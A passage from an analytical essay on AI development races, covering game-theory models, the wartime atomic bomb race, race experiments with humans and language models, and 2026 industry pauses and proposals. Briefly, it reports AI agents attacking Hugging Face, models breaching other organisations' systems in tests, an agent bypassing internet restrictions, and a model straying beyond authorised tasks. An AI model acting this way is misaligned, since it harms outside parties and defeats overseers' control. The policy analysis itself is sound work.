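A company would probably not hide a finished system for as long as several of these delays. With the milder figures used earlier, where racing adds 6.7% a year to a firm's profit and the hazard is 3%, the limit is about 18 years. So if developers hide their systems for months, secrecy is most likely to break a pause when the danger is barely high enough to support one, or when profits respond much faster than in these examples. However, the model assumes that a system creates risk only once its owner deploys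 it, so it leaves out any disaster that a hidden system might cause.

The paper suggests that evaluators working inside a company, like those Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, could shorten or remove the delay by tracking the company's unreleased models. To do this, they would have to report the company's pace to its rivals, not just report on the safety of each model.

Slow news does more damage when firms that stop can never restart, as in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model. With instant news, both firms eventually stop, but if the news takes too long on average, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and the rival's progress continues to endanger both. If news travels fast enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Under a further condition on payoffs, they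 overshoot the limit for instant news by an average amount that is at most proportional to the delay.

Better monitoring can also make things worse in this model. When firms have only moderate trust that their rival is willing to stop, faster detection means a firm loses less by waiting for the rival to stop first. Better monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and monitoring may have to improve further to restore it.

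### Sharing the discoveries themselves

Monitoring reveals how fast a laboratory is moving but leaves its methods private. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan asks what would happen if every laboratory published its capability findings at once.

All the laboratories would then work from the same frontier and arrive together. A laboratory that did more research would speed up its rivals as much as itself, so it could not improve its chance of winning the prize. It would also have to count all the hazard added by speeding up the whole industry, not just its own share.

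The laboratories would therefore slow to the pace set by a common rule, which in Gan's main case cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. The risk would be 12% if they kept their research separate but the prize no longer depended on speed, so most of the reduction comes from removing the reward for being ahead.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases would fall short of this:

- **Delay.** A laboratory that publishes late keeps a head start until it does. With Gan's figures, being six months ahead of two equal rivals raises its chance of winning from 33% to 44%.
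- **Private research.** Laboratories would keep some work to themselves, which would give them a private reason to hurry again.
- **Foreign rivals.** Published findings also reach developers abroad, whom the model leaves out.

The foreign rivals seem the hardest to deal with. An industry could agree on publication deadlines and inspect its members for hidden research, but it could not keep a published method from everyone else. The unilateralist's curse also applies to irreversible acts such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The proposition is most useful for explaining why laboratories race, and it is a weak argument for releasing everything.

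It also describes an industry in which everyone publishes. If only one laboratory published its capability research, its rivals could move faster and would still have a private prize to win.

### The race with Germany for the atomic bomb

The models so far concern competitors who really are competing. The scientists who started the American atomic bomb project wrongly believed that their rival was in the race. Haydn Belfield tells their story in *Are you really in a race?*, drawing mainly on books by Richard Rhodes and Daniel Ellsberg.

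The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years because he feared its use in weapons. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American project. They reasonably feared that Germany would build a bomb first, since German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom.

According to Belfield, Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942. Its leaders expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Belfield adds that Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading physicist, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Six months after Germany's decision, the Americans achieved their first chain reaction, and they kept racing to build a bomb before Germany did, although Germany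 was no longer pursuing a full programme.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat began working on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one. In late 1944, at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, he learned that Germany had abandoned its project, and he asked to leave. He was the only scientist to resign for this reason, and he was pressured to keep it secret. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the others kept working. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilard asking the United States to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Einstein, quoted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known Germany would fail.

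Better information might have changed the decision in 1942, when fear of Germany was still the main reason for the project. By late 1944 the same information had little effect. The project had money, staff and a nearly finished weapon, and the United States was still at war with Japan. The formal models of racing assume that players act on what they learn, but most people at Los Alamos did not.

Belfield thinks the scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade. This is a guess about what would have happened without the wartime project, although the Soviet Union's use of stolen American research supports the idea that one country's progress can speed up another's. He acknowledges that countries have also underestimated their rivals. American officials, for example, expected the Soviet Union to take ten years to build a bomb, and it took four. His cases show that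 a feared race can be imaginary, but they don't show how often this happens.

### What a cautious team should reveal

A cautious team may calm its rivals by proving that it has a long lead, or provoke them by revealing that it is only just ahead. But a team often cannot know how long its lead is unless its rivals also reveal something about their progress. If it announces only long leads, rivals will take its silence as a sign that the race is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not model the choice of what to reveal, since they fix in advance what each state knows. They warn against exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress, because states that believe such claims will expect a small lead to be decisive and take less care.

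A team that is holding back has more reason to be open about its pace. In the two-firm model, a firm is more tempted to cheat the longer its rival would take to notice. If a cautious team lets evaluators into its laboratory, it removes only its own temptation, so it should offer that access in exchange for its rivals doing the same. Evaluators can confirm that a team has slowed down without publishing anything that would help others catch up.

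The case for publishing capability findings is much weaker, unless rivals publish theirs too and there are no outsiders to worry about. Safety findings, by contrast, lower the risk in Gan's model, even though laboratories respond by going somewhat faster. A leader could also trade its discoveries for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a pact in which a laggard gives up a dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader must choose discoveries that are valuable to the laggard but do not help it build that technology.

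A team that enters a race because of a particular rival should also keep checking that the rival is really racing. Belfield considers this information very valuable, and warns experts to be careful when others stress the need for secrecy. The experience at Los Alamos suggests that a team should decide before the work starts what evidence would be enough to stop it, and who would have the authority to stop it.

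## Whether caution survives competition: experiments and developers' conduct

Most of the scientists at Los Alamos kept working after their reason for starting was gone. The race-to-safety argument works only if a team keeps its original purpose and stays careful while rivals gain on it. Researchers have begun to test this with games played for money, and in 2026 the leading AI companies made several decisions that tested their own caution.

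### People in a model AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants, each playing a company in a technological race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5. An unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, 2.4 rather than 1 against a safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one.

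From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players could not plan to switch to unsafe play just before the end. The player who had advanced furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. A loser kept the points from each round, however often they had chosen unsafe development.

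The table gives one player's expected points if both players stick to one choice for nine rounds, the average length of a race.

| Maximum setback risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10%, unsafe development has a higher payoff whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, each of these players does best by copying the other, as in the stag hunt.

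However, players could mix the two choices. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe step in nine rounds wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that step carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and the expected payoff is 99 points instead of 59. A player who is always safe can never win outright and can share the prize only with someone equally careful.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. After the first round, they chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the table of averages is clear.) Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

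The rival's last move mattered more. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, a player's odds of doing the same were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one further ahead was less likely to choose unsafe development next, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, the pattern disappeared or reversed.

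These findings are associations from exploratory analyses, since each move depended on the whole history of the race. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. If players do copy each other, copying could help or hurt a cautious team, because a rival would be more likely to play safe after a safe move than after an unsafe one.

### Language models in the same race

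In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, with each model playing both companies. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human figure of 56%, and three Google Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

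Those averages combine different responses to risk. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe on nearly every move at the lowest risk and on almost none at the highest. This fits the payoffs, since two unsafe players do better than two safe ones when the maximum risk is 10%. It also resembles a theoretical version of the game in which successful strategies spread by imitation. That version predicts unsafe play 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People adjusted to the risk far less than Claude Opus 5 or the simulated players in the theoretical version.

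Instructions affected the models much more than risk preferences affected people. Pham and colleagues gave several models a description of their company's executive, which ranged from very averse to risk to very willing to take it. Switching from the most averse description to the most willing raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A model's caution in this game is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave for an operator who wanted to win.

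Pham and colleagues also ran races with more companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither showed the steady decline in safety that the 2013 arms-race model usually predicts as companies are added.

Adding companies also changed the payoffs, so this was not a clean test of that model. If every company is safe, each earns 0.33 points a round with three companies, earns nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five. GPT-5.4-nano's 84% is not directly comparable with its 54% in the two-company race, because the two sets of races had different conditions.

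The models may not have understood the game either. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison did not take this test and may have done better.

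### A private setback and a shared catastrophe

In both studies, a reckless winner harms only itself. This rule comes from earlier work such as *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), where a disaster wipes out the gains of the teams that took the risk.

In that model, unsafe teams develop *s* times as fast as safe ones and lose everything with probability *p*. When the final prize matters far more than income along the way, two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones if (1 − *p*)*s* is greater than 1. With *s* at 1.5, as in the experiments, the teams as a group do better by being unsafe whenever *p* is below 33%. Between 33% and 78%, they would do better by being safe, but teams that imitate whoever is doing well still tend to become unsafe. These thresholds leave out harm to anyone outside the race. If a disaster harmed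 everyone, unsafe development would be bad for society at much lower values of *p*.

Sharing the harm would also change the players' incentives, sometimes in favour of unsafe development. Suppose that in the human experiment a winner's setback wiped out both players' points, with a single draw for both if they tied. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player facing a rival who is always unsafe could then expect 0.5 points from staying safe, instead of 5.4, but still 6.8 from developing unsafely too. Staying safe would no longer protect the player, as in Tan's model, where players race however large the loss.

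But people may take more care when they could hurt others than when only a few pounds are at stake. The two effects work in opposite directions, and neither experiment measures which is stronger.

### Experiments on the unilateralist's curse

Caution can also fail because someone misjudges a danger, even if they don't want to beat a rival. Lewis, Allen and colleagues tested this in *It Only Takes One* (2024), with eight experiments on 1,518 people. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers and judges, and AI researchers responded to scenarios. In others, members of the public played games for money.

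People usually acted too often, as the theory of the unilateralist's curse predicts. Many went ahead when their own information only slightly favored acting, even though others might have known more. But people also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes stopped them from doing things that seemed worthwhile. This dislike reduced excessive action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

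In *Unilateralist*, Baldava describes the game from the fifth experiment and simulates it on a computer. A reward lies in one of two boxes, A or B. The group opens A unless at least one member chooses B. Each member first decides how reliable a hint pointing to B must be for them to choose B, then receives a private hint with a stated reliability between 51% and 100%.

By Baldava's approximation of the results, people in groups of three playing for a cent used a threshold of about 76% on average, very close to the best threshold of about 75%. In a group of ten, the best threshold is about 90%, but people still used only 76%. If all ten use 76%, they wrongly open B in 46% of the rounds where the reward is in A. With a threshold of 90%, they do so in about 10% of those rounds, but they also miss the reward in about 10% of the rounds where it is in B. People therefore seem to know they should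 be careful, but not that they should be more careful as the group grows.

Lewis and colleagues found people most restrained when few actors were involved and the stakes were high, as they are when developers decide whether to release a dangerous AI system. But a race may weaken this restraint. A developer who believes a rival will soon release a similar system can feel that the outcome does not depend on its own decision, and so it need not fear being solely responsible.

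### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

In these experiments, a cautious player loses a few pounds at most, whereas a leading AI company that is cautious can lose customers, staff and investors. One such company's decisions in 2026 can be read either as competition wearing down its caution or as a cautious company staying in the race and moving its rivals towards safety.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change follows the reasoning Anthropic gives for its own existence, that a careful company which stops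 alone leaves frontier development to others.

The change fits the first reading well. The company's promise had depended only on its safeguards, but after the change it also depended on its rivals' progress. If every company adopted the same condition, at most one could have a significant lead over all the others, so the rest would have no duty to pause.

Anthropic's condition also fits poorly with the version of the 2013 race in which one team commits itself to full safety. In that game, a commitment by the stronger team reduces the risk most when its lead is short, but Anthropic would pause only if it had a long lead. The comparison is loose, since the committed team in the game keeps working rather than pausing.

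A defender of the second reading can reply that the old pledge was of little use if keeping it would have forced Anthropic out of the frontier. On this view, dropping a promise that would have helped its rivals let the company stay in a position to influence them. Its conduct later in the year gives this reply some support.

### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. After its own models breached other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic also halted some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

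By 19 August, Siegler thought the industry looked like a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and nobody overtakes (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). He noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. But the White House was planning to vet the most capable models before their wide release, and other AI leaders had endorsed Hassabis's proposal for a body to test models across the industry.

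The companies slowed down only after their systems had attacked real targets, which could be taken as evidence that competition erodes caution. The pauses are weak evidence that caution survives competition, because OpenAI had its own reason to stop and did not need Anthropic's example. They suggest that a limited accident can slow more than one competitor at once, at least for a few weeks. This fits the stag hunt better than it fits Tan's expectation that a warning shot would change little by itself.

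### The call to pace the frontier and the White House Accord

Amodei publicly called for a slower pace on 12 September. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing down. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies.

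OpenAI soon followed its statements about restraint with action. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that the company had stopped training its most capable models after another agent got around its restrictions. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model it planned to release in October, after tests in which the model did not reliably keep to the tasks it was authorised to do.

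Shelving a finished product is better evidence of caution than a statement of support, because the company gives up income. But OpenAI's decision is still weak evidence that Anthropic influenced it. Amodei's call may have made the decision easier to defend, but the test results were reason enough to shelve the product. A company also has a commercial motive not to sell a product that exceeds its instructions.

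On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its promise of outside audits resembles Anthropic's offer, two weeks earlier, to admit outside evaluators, so a supporter of Anthropic can cite the accord as an example of one company's practice spreading to others. But the accord is voluntary and, as Gan noted, sets no limit on speed, the part of Amodei's proposal that would have required a sacrifice from developers.

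Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use, disagreed with both Amodei and Altman about slowing down, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese-language article on the companies' proposals. UA.News also reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, because competition law may treat such an agreement between rivals as a cartel. Companies that would all prefer to slow down may therefore need a law allowing it before they can safely agree to do so.

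### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage of the announcement. Amodei wrote that the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning that it does what its developers intend. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of a rival would lose half its lead by pausing for six weeks.

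This is the strongest case for the view that caution can survive competition. No accident forced Anthropic to act, and its lead was so short that its February policy probably did not require a pause. It had sold shares to the public eleven days earlier. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the company had already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

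Several details make the sacrifice look smaller. UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay and would recover part of the lost time. Anthropic's share price rose 16% on the day of the announcement, although a broker's favourable report and the company's entry into a major share index may explain much of that. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough to resume, though it says it will extend the delay if they are not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

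Within hours of the announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal. They wanted a limit on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, and the limit would rise as safety methods improved. A company would have to show that it had reliable protection for one level of capability before moving to the next.

OpenAI's detailed proposal appeared within hours, so it was probably already in preparation, although the timing makes it look as though Anthropic had moved its rival again. Altman and Brockman did not say what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate the company's proposed measure of intelligence differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Rivals therefore could not easily check each other's compliance with the limit.

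Amodei proposed more specific rules and wanted Congress to make them law. One would make a company wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. In the first 14 days after training, the company could use the model for safety and security work but not for capabilities research. In the terms of the formal models, these are common rules because they would slow Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic.

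All these proposals may also be self-interested. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that each new generation of models costs far more than the last, so the leading companies may welcome a slower race because it saves them money. The charge of regulatory capture grew stronger in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate over AI is loud and most people distrust the industry. If slowing down is profitable, a company's willingness to do so is weak evidence of how it would behave when caution cost it money.

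Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the two companies, left Anthropic in September and accused both companies of rushing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives.

### The missing comparison

Judging whether Anthropic has made the race safer requires knowing how the other companies would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, which the break-even calculation represents as *r*₀, the risk if the cautious team stays out.

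Suppose an expert could score OpenAI's precautions in 2026 and gave them 6 out of 10. If OpenAI would have scored 5 without Anthropic, the second reading is right and Anthropic made its rival safer. If it would have scored 8, competition from Anthropic did more harm than Anthropic's example did good. The pauses, the shelved release and the accord help to establish the 6, but they don't show what OpenAI would have scored without Anthropic.

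Even a world without Anthropic is hard to describe, and each version of it gives a different *r*₀. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so they might have stayed there and made OpenAI more careful, or they might have helped it move faster. Other people might have started a similar company. Google and OpenAI would still have been rivals, and a serious accident might have come earlier, later or not at all.

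The order of events also does not establish whether one developer slowed down because the other did. OpenAI and Anthropic saw the same incidents, faced the same politicians and hired from the same group of researchers. When one slowed down shortly after the other, it may have been copying its rival or responding to the same news. Fernández Domingos and Han could not confidently separate cause from association even after watching 173 races under fixed rules, and there has been only one real AI race to observe.

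Both readings can also be partly true. Anthropic could have hurried its rivals in some years and made them more careful in others, or improved their testing while shortening the time they had for it. Estimating the net effect requires counting both the good and the bad examples.

A laboratory experiment could help answer this by giving some players no rival, some an ordinary rival, and others a rival required to choose safe development every time. If a disaster cost both players their earnings, the differences between the groups would show how much competition reduces caution and whether a committed safe player slows its opponent. Neither of the race experiments included this comparison.

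For real companies, internal records are the best substitute. Emails from the court case between Musk and Altman show that fear of Google was one reason OpenAI was founded. Similar records from 2026 might show whether a company delayed a model because of its own test results, government pressure or a rival's example.
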